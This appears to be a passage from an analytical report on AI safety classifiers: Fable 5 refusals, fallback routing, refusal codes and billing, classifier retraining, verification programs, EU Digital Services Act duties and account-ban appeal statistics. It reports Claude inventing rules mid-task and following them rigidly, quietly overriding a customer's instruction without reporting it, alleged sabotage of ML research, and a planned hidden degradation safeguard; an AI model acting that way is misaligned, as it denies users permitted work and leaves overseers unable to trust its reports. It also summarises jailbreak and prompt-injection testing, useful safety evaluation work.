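Journalists at The Verge found the same problem in biology. According to a Chinese summary of their test, IT之家's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026), Fable 5 wouldn't describe a cell membrane or explain how mRNA vaccines work, what causes hay fever or how asthma drugs work. It sometimes answered a few basic questions, such as "What is DNA?". The Verge's questions were open-ended, so the exam format can't have caused all the blocks in the pseudonymous test.

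The two tests agree less well on chemistry. The Verge found Fable 5 more willing to answer questions about chemistry and cybersecurity than about biology, and Fable 5 briefly described the explosive TNT without giving instructions for making it. In the exam test, Fable 5 blocked 9 of 15 college chemistry questions. Differences in the questions or the software could explain the disagreement.

The computer security result needs similar caution. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the security news site CSO that Fable 5 had routed routine work such as incident response and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. Lee was asking for help with tasks, whereas multiple-choice questions test knowledge of concepts, so a filter aimed at tasks could easily let all 15 exam questions through and still interfere with a security analyst's work.

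The blocked exam questions also produced an error message instead of an answer from Opus 4.8. The message said that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy, even when the question was about giraffes. According to the author, one such error could stop an entire automated job involving several AI agents.

### What a refusal now tells the developer

Anthropic now returns one of five category codes with most classifier refusals. Its billing rule differs between them.

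| Code | What it covers | Charged if the refusal comes before any output |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Help with cyber harm, such as malware | No |
| bio | Help with biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Requests to write out the model's internal reasoning in the answer | Yes |
| general_harms | Other areas of the usage policy | No |
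| null | No named category | No |

Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work can trigger four of the five codes. The fifth, reasoning_extraction, is easy to trigger by accident. For example, a harmless request could fail because a developer's program asks for answers in a fixed format with a field called "reasoning". Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category, so the developer has to change the prompt.

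The code frontier_llm improves on the hidden safeguard because a researcher at least learns that a rule about AI development caused the refusal. But the explanation that comes with a code may add little. In Anthropic's example, the explanation for refusing a request under "cyber" is that it could enable cyber harm. Patro would learn from a similar message that the filter had flagged a biological risk, but not which part of a plan to translate software had triggered it.

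Since the wording of the explanations can change, as mentioned earlier, an auditor should group refusals by code.

The response also records which model wrote the answer. When a fallback occurs, a marker in the answer names the model that declined, the model that took over and the category responsible. A separate usage record lists each attempt.

An auditor who counted only the markers would miss some of the affected answers. After one fallback, the system can send later turns of the conversation straight to the fallback model, and those turns have no marker because no model declined them. To find them, the auditor has to look for usage records that have an entry for the fallback model but none for the model the customer requested.

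The billing rule is unusual because it depends on the classifier's measured errors. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for early refusals only in categories where it measures "low volumes of false positives". It says the charges are meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, since an attacker who tries thousands of wordings has to pay for each one.

A classifier can produce few false positives and still have low precision. Suppose the frontier_llm classifier still flagged 0.03% of requests, and half of those flags were wrong (an invented share). It would produce only 150 false positives per million requests, but half of the charges would fall on people who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic doesn't give the measured figures with the rule, so customers can't check how precise the classifier is.

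The rule gives some indication of which filters Anthropic trusts. By September, Anthropic was charging for biology refusals, three months after Fable 5 had blocked every high-school biology question in the exam test. It wasn't charging for cybersecurity refusals, which suggests that it still measured more false positives for cybersecurity.

A wrongful charge is usually small. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens at launch, so a refused request of 412 tokens, the length in Anthropic's example, would have cost less than half a cent. A request with 300,000 tokens of a company's code would have cost about $3, and an automated tool might send it many times.

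### The August retraining

Anthropic retrained the biology classifier in August, after rewriting its constitution with advice from experts inside and outside the company. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Anthropic expected users to notice the difference most in everyday health questions and biology lessons, and promised healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks.

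The 85% is a relative reduction, so the share of questions still blocked depends on the starting rate. If the reduction applied evenly to the biology, chemistry and medicine questions in the exam test, the share blocked would fall from 71% to about 11%. Blocks on simple coursework may have fallen further because Anthropic wrote exceptions specifically for harmless uses. The exam test's questions and scripts are saved in a form that makes it easy to repeat, so a rerun could settle how much the rates changed.

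Not all users considered the problem solved. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one who joked after the update that Fable 5 still refused to explain how babies are made.

Anthropic deliberately kept blocking requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and now sent them to Claude Opus 5. The company considers these subjects dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can help someone develop a drug or make a weapon. Its example is captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

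A chemist who asked Fable 5 for help with similar work today might well be blocked. As with OpenAI's biology monitor, the block wouldn't count as a false positive, because the policy covers dual-use research. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research, so a low false positive rate wouldn't mean that biologists could use it for their work.

Anthropic also keeps what it calls a safety margin, blocking requests that are very likely harmless but close to dual-use work. It counts these blocks as false positives, so some of the remaining errors are intentional, and better training data won't remove them unless Anthropic also narrows the margin.

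### Fewer cybersecurity blocks in September

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) includes safeguards among the customer complaints the company had tried to address. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), a review of the release by the software blogger paddo, reports that the new cybersecurity safeguards blocked 60% fewer harmless requests. Claude Code users could also expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session.

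Anthropic changed the rules at the same time. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 blocked. It still can't search compiled programs, whose source code isn't visible, because Anthropic considers that more typical of attackers. So some of the drop in interruptions may come from the looser rule rather than a more accurate classifier.

The 60% cut is again a relative figure. It could mean that the false positive rate fell from 5% to 2%, which would still be a nuisance, or from 0.5% to 0.2%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 adds that the model's safeguards are still more likely to fire than those of Opus 5. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the new model is better at hacking.

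A coding benchmark gives some idea of how much the false positives reduce performance. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation, formal proofs and computational biology, and paddo found no cybersecurity tasks among them. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, while Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which the safeguards intervened.

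Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance could account for part of the difference. Anthropic also ran the test with an earlier, less precise version of the cybersecurity safeguards, so users may lose less work with the released version. Still, the benchmark measures lost work, which the 60% and 85% figures do not.

### What happened to missed requests

A drop in fallbacks doesn't show whether a classifier misses more harmful requests than before. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the biology filter used to stop 10,000 requests, of which 100 were dangerous, and now stops 1,500. It might still catch all 100 dangerous requests and wrongly stop 1,400 others, or it might catch only 50 and wrongly stop 1,450. Fallbacks fall by 85% in both cases, and because dangerous requests are so rare, missing half of them would barely change the total.

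When Fable 5 blocked almost all biology requests, it presumably caught nearly all the dangerous ones. A narrower filter could miss more of them, but not inevitably, because Anthropic retrained the classifier instead of only raising its threshold, and a better classifier can reduce both misses and false positives. Anthropic says it verified that the new version would "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. It doesn't say how often, which an outsider would need to know to estimate the miss rate.

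The published evidence on misses mostly concerns cybersecurity. At launch, Fable 5 complied with none of an outside partner's harmful single-message requests, even when they used 30 publicly known techniques for getting around safeguards. Outside testers in a reward program found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. But the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test, so longer testing might have found one.

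Fable 5 returned on July 1, after US export controls had forced Anthropic to withdraw it for almost three weeks. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the attack technique that had prompted the controls "in over 99% of cases". That figure measures recall for one known technique and doesn't cover others that attackers might find.

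A request that the classifier catches can still lead to harm, because another model answers it. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. In one of these tests, the system sent 64% of requests to a fallback model, and all the successful attacks involved answers from that model. None of Fable 5.1's own 2,826 answers led to a successful attack.

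According to paddo, this shows that the fallback sends the riskiest traffic to the model with the weakest defenses. The comparison is a little unfair to the fallback model, since the classifiers may have sent it the more dangerous requests. The fallback model is also worse at hacking, which is why Anthropic uses it. But a log of classifier decisions would list these requests as correctly flagged, even though the attacks succeeded.

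### Verification before the block

Anthropic offers verification programs for professionals whose work regularly triggers the filters. The Cyber Verification Program serves security teams, and the Life Sciences Verification Program serves biologists and medical researchers. Accepted organizations get looser safeguards, which Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* presents as a way to reduce interruptions to legitimate security work.

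On October 6, Anthropic expanded its cybersecurity program from one level of access to three and added Mythos models to a program that had covered only Opus and Sonnet. The program is open to customers on paid plans, according to Anthropic's support page. Customers who use Claude through Microsoft's cloud must first link their account, according to the application instructions. According to an earlier version of the support page, Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days and didn't yet offer the program through Amazon's or Google's cloud service.

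Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form, which is for users who have run into blocks, excludes organizations whose contracts stop Anthropic from keeping their data. These may include security firms and hospitals with particularly sensitive material. Anthropic presumably wants to be able to review what approved users do with the extra access.

In a September email to one applicant, Anthropic (2026) said it would continue to block some work, such as ransomware development, even for approved organizations. It also offered a form for reporting suspected false positives. Anthropic asks customers to first check that they have given the right organization ID and that their work falls within their approval, and its staff will then review the specific block. This is closer to an appeal than the rest of the program, but Anthropic describes the benefit as better safeguards over time and doesn't promise to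 reverse a decision.

According to paddo, the life sciences program had enrolled its first participants by September and was limited to US organizations. By November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described both programs as recently expanded.

Verification suits a company that knows its work will set off the filters. It does little for someone with a single question about hay fever, who has no institution to vouch for them and no reason to expect a block. Patro's lab might qualify, but it would have to go through a biosecurity check to get help translating software.

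It can also fail the people it is meant for. In a discussion that paddo cites, one user who claimed to be in the cybersecurity program said Fable was still unusable for writing attack-detection software. Another said that Anthropic loosened the safeguards by organization, not by user. These are two anonymous comments, so they are useful only as examples of problems to look for.

The programs also make the error figures harder to interpret. If many biologists move to a version with looser safeguards, the ordinary filter will receive fewer legitimate research requests and wrongly block fewer of them, even if it hasn't improved. Approval for a program doesn't show whether an earlier block was wrong, so approval rates can't be used as overturn rates.

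### A limit without a classifier

Anthropic kept strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards in Fable 5.2, which it released on November 9. It also limited some of the model's AI research skills during training, including its ability to write kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. An Anthropic spokesperson said this made it about as capable as Claude Opus 5.5 in that area, according to Pearl.

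The spokesperson was responding to a developer who accused Claude models of sabotaging machine-learning research. Anthropic denied that it degrades answers to requests for help with this research, which it had planned to do in June. It attributed some of the complaints to "overcaution", in which Claude makes up rules during a long task and then follows them too rigidly. Users can ask the model to review and delete these rules.

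The head of a dating company complained that Claude had quietly stopped the company's software from using customers' skin-tone preferences. If the account is accurate, the model overrode an instruction without reporting it, which would be hard to distinguish from the hidden safeguard that Anthropic had abandoned. Many people would sympathize with the model's choice but would probably still want it to refuse openly.

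Skills that Anthropic has limited in training and rules that the model invents do not trigger a classifier. The record shows no refusal code, change of model or flag, so a developer can detect either one only by comparing the model's work with another model's.

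## The EU Digital Services Act and the duty to give reasons and report errors

The companies described so far mostly decided for themselves what to tell a blocked user and which error rates to publish. The EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022) sets legal minimums for both. Online services must explain many of their moderation decisions to the people affected and publish accuracy figures for their automated systems. But legislators had social networks and online marketplaces in mind, and it is still unclear how much of the Act applies when a chatbot blocks a prompt.

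### Who has to do what

The duties depend on the kind of service, and the broadest kind is the intermediary service. A hosting service is an intermediary that stores information its users provide, at their request. An online platform is a hosting service that also makes that information available to the public, as a social network does. Once a platform or search engine has 45 million monthly users in the EU, the European Commission (the EU's executive body) can designate it as "very large", which subjects it to further duties.

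| Article | Duty | Who it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Give users a point of contact that doesn't rely only on automated tools | All intermediary services |
| 14 | Describe moderation tools, including algorithmic decisions, in the terms of service | All intermediary services |
| 15 | Report on moderation at least once a year, including the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools | All intermediary services except small companies |
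| 17 | Send affected users a statement of reasons | Hosting services of any size |
| 20 | Offer a free internal complaints system | Online platforms except small companies |
| 21 | Take part in out-of-court dispute settlement | Online platforms except small companies |
| 24 | File statements of reasons in a public database | Online platforms except small companies |
| 42 | Break accuracy figures down by language | Very large online platforms |

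The exceptions for small companies end if the Commission designates their service as very large.

Article 17 is the most important provision for users whose content a classifier has blocked. It requires a hosting service to give a user a statement of reasons if it removes, disables access to or demotes their content, cuts off their payments, or suspends their account or part of the service it provides them, because what they provided is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The statement is due by the day the restriction starts. The service doesn't have to send one if it has no contact details for the user, or if the content is deceptive bulk advertising.

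The service has to name the rule, explain why the content breaks it and set out the facts it relied on. It must also disclose whether software detected the content or played a part in the decision, and tell the user how to challenge it. American lenders have to explain less, since they needn't say why a factor counted against an applicant. If Article 17 applied to the coffee drinker's blocked request, "Violence, 0.3" would not be enough. But a service can leave out the score, the threshold and the classifier's version, so a user could have good grounds to dispute a decision and still be unable to reproduce it.

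The duty to give reasons also covers demotion, where a platform shows a post to fewer people. Users would rarely notice this on their own, just as they couldn't see the hidden safeguard Anthropic planned for Claude Fable 5.

Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain about a decision. The platform may use software to help handle the complaint, but qualified staff must supervise the outcome, which can't be decided "solely on the basis of automated means". People who reported someone else's content can also complain if the platform left it up. This lets the public contest false negatives, which most appeal systems don't allow. It would do little for private chatbot conversations, where there is usually no third person to notice what the classifier missed.

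A user who is still unhappy can choose an independent dispute body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. It charges users little or nothing, and if the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. But the body's decision doesn't bind the platform. The user can also go to court at any stage.

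Article 15 requires "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools, without specifying how to calculate them. A company could have reported only overall accuracy, which can be very high even for a classifier that never flags anything, as the first section showed. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) later set out standard reporting templates, with a section for automated moderation and its accuracy. According to the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Transparency Reports*, very large services report twice a year and others report once a year.

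### One set of codes for every platform

Each statement that a platform files in the public database is a form made up mostly of standard codes, which the European Commission's *API and Schema* lists in full. Suppose a user publishes a custom chatbot for people recovering from anorexia, and a classifier removes it because it talks about starving. The platform's record might look like this:

| Field | Entry in this invented case | What the platform can enter |
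|---|---|---|
| Category | Self-harm | One of 16 categories |
| Keyword | Content promoting eating disorders | One or more from a longer list, or nothing |
| Restriction | Removal of content | A listed type, such as removal, demotion or account suspension |
| Ground | Incompatible with the terms | Illegal, or incompatible with the terms |
| Rule | The platform's policy on self-harm | Up to 500 characters |
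| Explanation | Why the chatbot breaks that policy | Up to 2,000 characters |
| Facts | What the classifier found | Up to 5,000 characters |
| Automated detection | Yes | Yes or no |
| Automated decision | Fully automated | How far software made the decision |

Because every platform uses the same codes, a researcher can compare the number of self-harm removals on two services without first matching one company's categories to the other's. A researcher comparing Google's eight-digit numbers with OpenAI's thirteen categories would have to match them first. The annual and half-yearly reports now use the same categories and keywords as the database, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity*, so outsiders can also check whether a platform's totals match its individual records.

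The categories suit marketplaces and social networks better than AI models. They include animal welfare and unsafe products, but none is specifically for help with weapons or attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A company would probably file weapons requests under "risk for public security". Anthropic would most likely report its code for requests to reveal a model's reasoning under "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". An auditor would learn about as little from that category as from Google's "other".

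Keywords are optional, so a record can be valid with only the broad category. The Commission's sample record has no field for the classifier's score or version. An auditor who noticed a jump in self-harm removals couldn't tell from the records whether user behavior had changed or the platform had installed a new classifier.

The text fields could make up for some of this, but the database can't check whether they do. In the Commission's sample exchange, the system accepts a record that gives the facts of the case as "facts about the decision". This is only placeholder text, but it illustrates the weakness Brandes found in format checks.

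### What platforms actually file

Researchers began to examine the database soon after it opened in September 2023. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) covers all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the first 100 days, and *Automated Transparency* (2024) compares the form and the platforms' entries with what Article 17 requires. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports that these and other early studies found that platforms relied heavily on vague categories and usually cited their terms of service without identifying the provision. Other researchers have since tested language models that predict which clause of TikTok's policies a statement refers to, which a user needs to know in order to appeal.

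Trujillo and colleagues examined 630 million statements that the same eight platforms filed for the second half of 2025, after the Commission had aligned the database with the new templates. Many of the old problems remained. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but didn't mark any statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, which the researchers call implausible because X had supposedly acted on practically all of the content the day it appeared.

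X also labelled almost all of its roughly 218,000 statements as "synthetic media", the code for artificially generated content, while TikTok never used that label. Searching the database for moderation of AI-generated content would therefore give a badly distorted picture.

Some platforms appear to leave most of their decisions out of the database. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against users' content on its own initiative under its terms, but the database contains only about 170,000 of them. Snapchat reported 19.8 million and filed 690,000. Differences in how each system counts actions may explain part of these gaps, but probably not all. The Act requires platforms to file without undue delay, but the median time between a decision and its appearance in the database was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X.

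The records contain no posts and can't be linked to them, which protects users' privacy. Without the posts, researchers can check whether a statement is complete and consistent with the platform's other figures, but not whether the decision was right.

### What TikTok's 97.6% leaves out

The new templates require very large platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall for their automated moderation. The DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* recounts that in 2019, experts commissioned by Facebook asked the company to publish precision and recall rather than rely on appeal reversals alone, and Facebook gave a non-committal reply. Its report for late 2025 gives both figures, with recall at 52%.

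TikTok reported a precision of 97.6% for the same period, which, taken at face value, means that about one in 42 of its automated flags was wrong. If that rate also applied to all of the 258.7 million actions it reported taking on its own initiative under its terms, about 6.2 million of them would have been mistakes. TikTok also reported a recall of 93.8%, so it apparently missed about 6% of violating content.

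Neither figure shows how often TikTok removes an ordinary, permitted video. The false positive rate would, and it can be estimated by working out what share of the tested items broke the rules. If accuracy, precision and recall all describe the same items, that share is

π = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision].

With TikTok's accuracy of 91.8%, π comes to about 96%, so about 964 of every 1,000 items tested broke the rules and 36 didn't. TikTok's systems caught 904 of the 964 but also flagged about 22 of the 36 permitted items, which would be a false positive rate of around 60%. This estimate is rough because the test set had so few permitted items, and rounding alone could put the true rate anywhere above about 40%.

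TikTok presumably measured its systems on content that the systems or users had already flagged, because a random sample would look like this only if nearly everything on the platform broke the rules. The permitted items in such a set are likely to be unusually hard to classify, so the result doesn't mean that TikTok removes 60% of harmless videos.

The same calculation shows that the platforms' figures differ widely. The first three columns below are the companies' own figures, as Trujillo and colleagues report them, and the last is calculated from those figures.

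| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No possible value |

Facebook's 96% precision is slightly lower than TikTok's but may well be the more impressive result, because Facebook seems to have measured it on a sample much closer to ordinary traffic, where high precision is far harder to achieve. Facebook's low recall might also reflect this harder test, since a platform that checks only content it has already flagged will not find the violations that nobody noticed.

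YouTube's figures would mean that out of a million items, about 10,800 broke the rules and its systems caught 16, with an overall accuracy of 98.9%. Catching so few is hard to believe of a service that reported 30 million actions on its own initiative, so YouTube probably defined recall in an unusual way. It also submitted ranges where the template asks for averages. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of items, because a system with that precision and recall would be at least 88% accurate. Snapchat may have averaged each figure separately across countries.

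An overall figure can also hide poor results in particular languages, which is why Article 42 requires a breakdown by language. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven, while TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content. An average for Belgium combines Dutch and French, so a classifier that worked badly in one language could go unnoticed.

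### Which chatbot decisions count

All these duties are written for cases where a service restricts content that a user provided. With a chatbot, the user writes the prompt but the model writes the answer, so it isn't obvious which decisions the Act covers.

Microsoft states in a footnote to its *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* for the first half of 2026 that Bing's search and generative AI features do not generally carry out content moderation as the Act defines it. Microsoft argues that users don't provide the content in these products and Bing doesn't host it. On this view, a classifier that stops an answer is part of how the product works, like search ranking, and Microsoft describes its classifiers in the report voluntarily.

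The argument is strong for generated answers but weaker where Microsoft acts on something a user supplied, such as an uploaded picture, or suspends someone from Bing's image creator for breaking its terms.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue for a broader reading. The Act lists three kinds of intermediary service: those that only transmit information, those that store it briefly to speed up transmission, and hosting services. It calls search engines intermediary services but doesn't assign them to any of the three. Since the list appears to be complete, Lorente and Gardhouse reason that search engines must belong to one of these kinds, and that hosting fits best because search engines store people's queries to personalize results. ChatGPT also stores prompts, along with GPTs, which are customized versions of ChatGPT that users build and can publish. They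 conclude that ChatGPT is a hosting service that combines features of a search engine and a platform.

The argument is weakest on the requirement that a hosting service store information at the user's request. Someone who builds a GPT clearly wants OpenAI to keep it, but someone who asks a question mainly wants an answer, so Lorente and Gardhouse have to treat storage as an implied part of that request. They acknowledge that scholars haven't agreed on how to classify search engines. If the broader reading is right, the consequences are considerable, because Article 17 binds every hosting service.

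The table shows how Article 17 might apply to some common decisions. Only the first case is reasonably clear.

| What the company does | Does it owe a statement of reasons? |
|---|---|
| Removes a published GPT or disables a link to a shared conversation | Very likely, because it restricts content that a user provided and made available to others |
| Suspends an account because of the user's prompts | Probably, if the chatbot is a hosting service |
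| Blocks a private prompt | Unclear, because refusing one request may not count as suspending the service "in part" |
| Stops an answer that the model wrote | Doubtful, unless the reason for stopping it is the user's prompt |
| Sends the prompt to a weaker model | Unclear, since the user still gets an answer |

Most of the classifiers in this report work on the last three kinds of decision. The clearest duty therefore covers cases where a chatbot company acts most like a social network, but it may not cover the filters users encounter most often.

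### What the AI companies reported

Microsoft's report says that Bing's classifiers screen prompts and search queries for content such as self-harm, violence and hate. When one flags something, Bing may withhold the answer, change the subject or send the user to ordinary web search. Microsoft tracks precision, recall, over-blocking and under-blocking for these safeguards, and human reviewers oversee the figures, but the report doesn't include them, though outsiders would need them to assess the classifiers. Microsoft also reports appeals over Bing's image tools, which the next section covers.

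OpenAI's first report covers most of 2024. Its section headed "Indicators of accuracy and possible rate of error" gives no error rate and instead cites the 42% improvement that OpenAI had already announced to developers. This relative figure does not seem to satisfy the wording of Article 15.

According to the report, OpenAI used a specially trained version of its public moderation service to check shared ChatGPT conversations and GPTs, and software could automatically remove a GPT from the public store. OpenAI said that humans had typically reviewed the violations that led to account terminations. A separate automated system counted each account's violations, sent warnings and could end access after repeated violations.

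OpenAI used the standard templates for 2025. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists the covered services as ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, GPTs, the developer forum and the first version of the video generator Sora. The letter gives no accuracy figure and refers readers to separate spreadsheets for the authoritative disclosure.

It also explains how OpenAI filled in the codes. OpenAI filed warnings to users under the code for suspending the service, so a count of "suspensions" includes people who kept their access. If it removed an item and also closed the account, it counted two actions. It listed user reports under the category the user had chosen, even when its reviewers found a different violation or none. A blank field in the spreadsheets means the question doesn't apply, while a zero means it applies but nothing happened. A comparison of OpenAI's totals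 with TikTok's could be quite wrong, even though the two companies use the same codes.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers "some aspects" of Claude.ai from May to December 2025. The overview doesn't list these aspects, but web search seems to be one, since Anthropic describes working with its search provider to block illegal web addresses. Anthropic says its prompt classifiers also apply to features outside the Act's scope. It describes its classifiers as Claude models, prompted or specially trained, and says several can monitor a conversation at once. The overview gives no error rates, and the completed templates are in separate files.

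Anthropic says the template's format doesn't always suit a service like Claude.ai. The complaint is reasonable because the template has no obvious place for an answer that a classifier stopped halfway. But precision and recall are as meaningful for a chatbot's filter as for a social network's, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both published error figures of some kind for their weapons classifiers.

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

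On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category that until then included only Google Search and Bing. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU. The Commission regards ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts partly by searching the web, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The Act's general duties already applied to ChatGPT. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties for very large search engines, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. If it fails, it can face fines of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*.

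OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks its service creates, including risks to minors, mental well-being, public security and fundamental rights. Both false negatives and false positives could matter here. A filter that misses encouragement to self-harm endangers users, and one that wrongly blocks questions about a religion restricts their access to information. Independent auditors will check each year how OpenAI handles these risks, and they could reasonably ask for the classifier's false positive and false negative rates.

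Researchers may gain the most. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that researchers vetted by regulators will be able to request internal data to study systemic risks. If regulators agreed that the request concerned such a risk, a random sample of flagged prompts, with identifying details removed, could give researchers the real traffic that the black-box audits lacked.

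It is unclear how far these duties extend beyond search. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision doesn't seem to separate ChatGPT's functions, whereas the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but the Commission hasn't settled this. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries. If a classifier stops a prompt before ChatGPT has decided whether to search, it is hard to say whether the user was using the search engine.

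Trujillo and colleagues describe reporting accuracy by language as a duty of very large platforms, so OpenAI may be able to avoid it as the provider of a search engine. More importantly for users, Articles 17, 20 and 21 bind hosting services and online platforms, and ChatGPT's designation as a search engine doesn't make it either one. OpenAI already lets users challenge certain decisions under Article 20, which makes sense for published GPTs. But a person in Lyon whose private question about a medicine triggers a filter has no clear right to a reason or an appeal. Every intermediary service does owe its users a description of its moderation tools in its terms of service and a way to contact it that isn't solely automated.

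## Account bans, appeals and what reversed decisions show

AI companies ban accounts as well as blocking individual requests. A ban can harm a user far more than a single blocked request because it may cut off access to years of saved conversations and work. Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts of the accounts it bans, the appeals it receives and the bans it reverses.

### Bans and reversals at Anthropic

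Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. The last three columns of the table are calculated from Anthropic's rounded counts.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals ÷ bans | Reversals ÷ appeals | Reversals ÷ bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
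| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Appeals grew at about the same pace as bans in the latest period, but reversals grew about 25-fold. About 11% of appeals succeeded, compared with about 3% in the previous period. Reversals still equaled only about 0.4% of bans.

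Anthropic doesn't explain the rise in the overturn rate. Its mistaken bans may have grown faster than its correct ones. But the rate would also go up if reviewers became more lenient, or if Anthropic discovered one faulty check and restored the accounts of everyone who had appealed because of it.

The mix of bans may have changed too. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only bans for violating its usage policy, which covers harmful uses of Claude. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) also listed bans for breaching its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. A user whom Anthropic wrongly places in an unsupported country can probably prove the mistake more easily than one accused of making harmful requests. A larger share of location bans could therefore raise the overturn rate even if the content classifiers stayed the same.

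### Why neither percentage is an error rate

Calculating the share of bans that are wrong, or the false positive rate (the share of rule-abiding accounts that Anthropic bans), requires the number of wrongful bans. Appeals are a poor guide to that number because Anthropic received only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. If reviewers made no mistakes and every unappealed ban was correct, Anthropic wrongly banned about 42,000 accounts. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, it wrongly banned about 1.2 million.

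Many banned users have no reason to appeal. Someone who runs hundreds of fake accounts can open more, and someone who really is in an unsupported country has no grounds for an appeal. Anthropic doesn't break its total down by reason, but if accounts like these make up most of the 11.4 million, the 0.4% figure is very weak evidence about people whose conversations triggered a classifier. Wrongful bans could be far more common among them. Some innocent people also switch to a rival service instead of appealing.

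Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose 60,000 of the 398,000 appeals came from people Anthropic had wrongly banned, and reviewers restored 36,000 of them. If reviewers also wrongly restored 6,000 of the others, the total would be the 42,000 reversals Anthropic reported. That total would include 6,000 people whose bans were correct and omit 24,000 people who were wrongly banned.

The counts may also cover different bans, since someone banned in December may appeal in January. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* warns of slower replies after a recent launch. Appeals still pending at the end of June presumably count as appeals but not as reversals. If so, the final success rate would be higher than 11%.

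A random sample of bans would give a much better estimate. Suppose reviewers who didn't know why the system had acted re-examined 2,000 bans and found 40 wrong. The estimated share of wrongful bans would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5% to 2.7%, or roughly 170,000 to 310,000 accounts out of 11.4 million. A second group of reviewers could recheck some cases to show how often the first group erred. Anthropic would need to sample each reason for a ban separately, because a low error rate for fake accounts could hide a high one for self-harm or biology. To get the false positive rate, it would also need to estimate how many of its active accounts follow the rules.

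Large online platforms in the EU reverse a much bigger share of the decisions that users contest. Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* (2026) reports that the European Commission counted 165 million contested decisions over two years, and that platforms overturned 30% of them. Maynard's *DSA appeals* puts the share at 39.1% for the second half of 2025, or 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints that very large platforms decided and disclosed outcomes for. TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of these.

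Anthropic's lower overturn rate doesn't mean its bans are more accurate. The EU figures include removals of single posts, which people may contest for different reasons than the loss of an account. A company that readily admits mistakes will also have a higher rate than one that rejects nearly every appeal.

### What Microsoft and OpenAI publish

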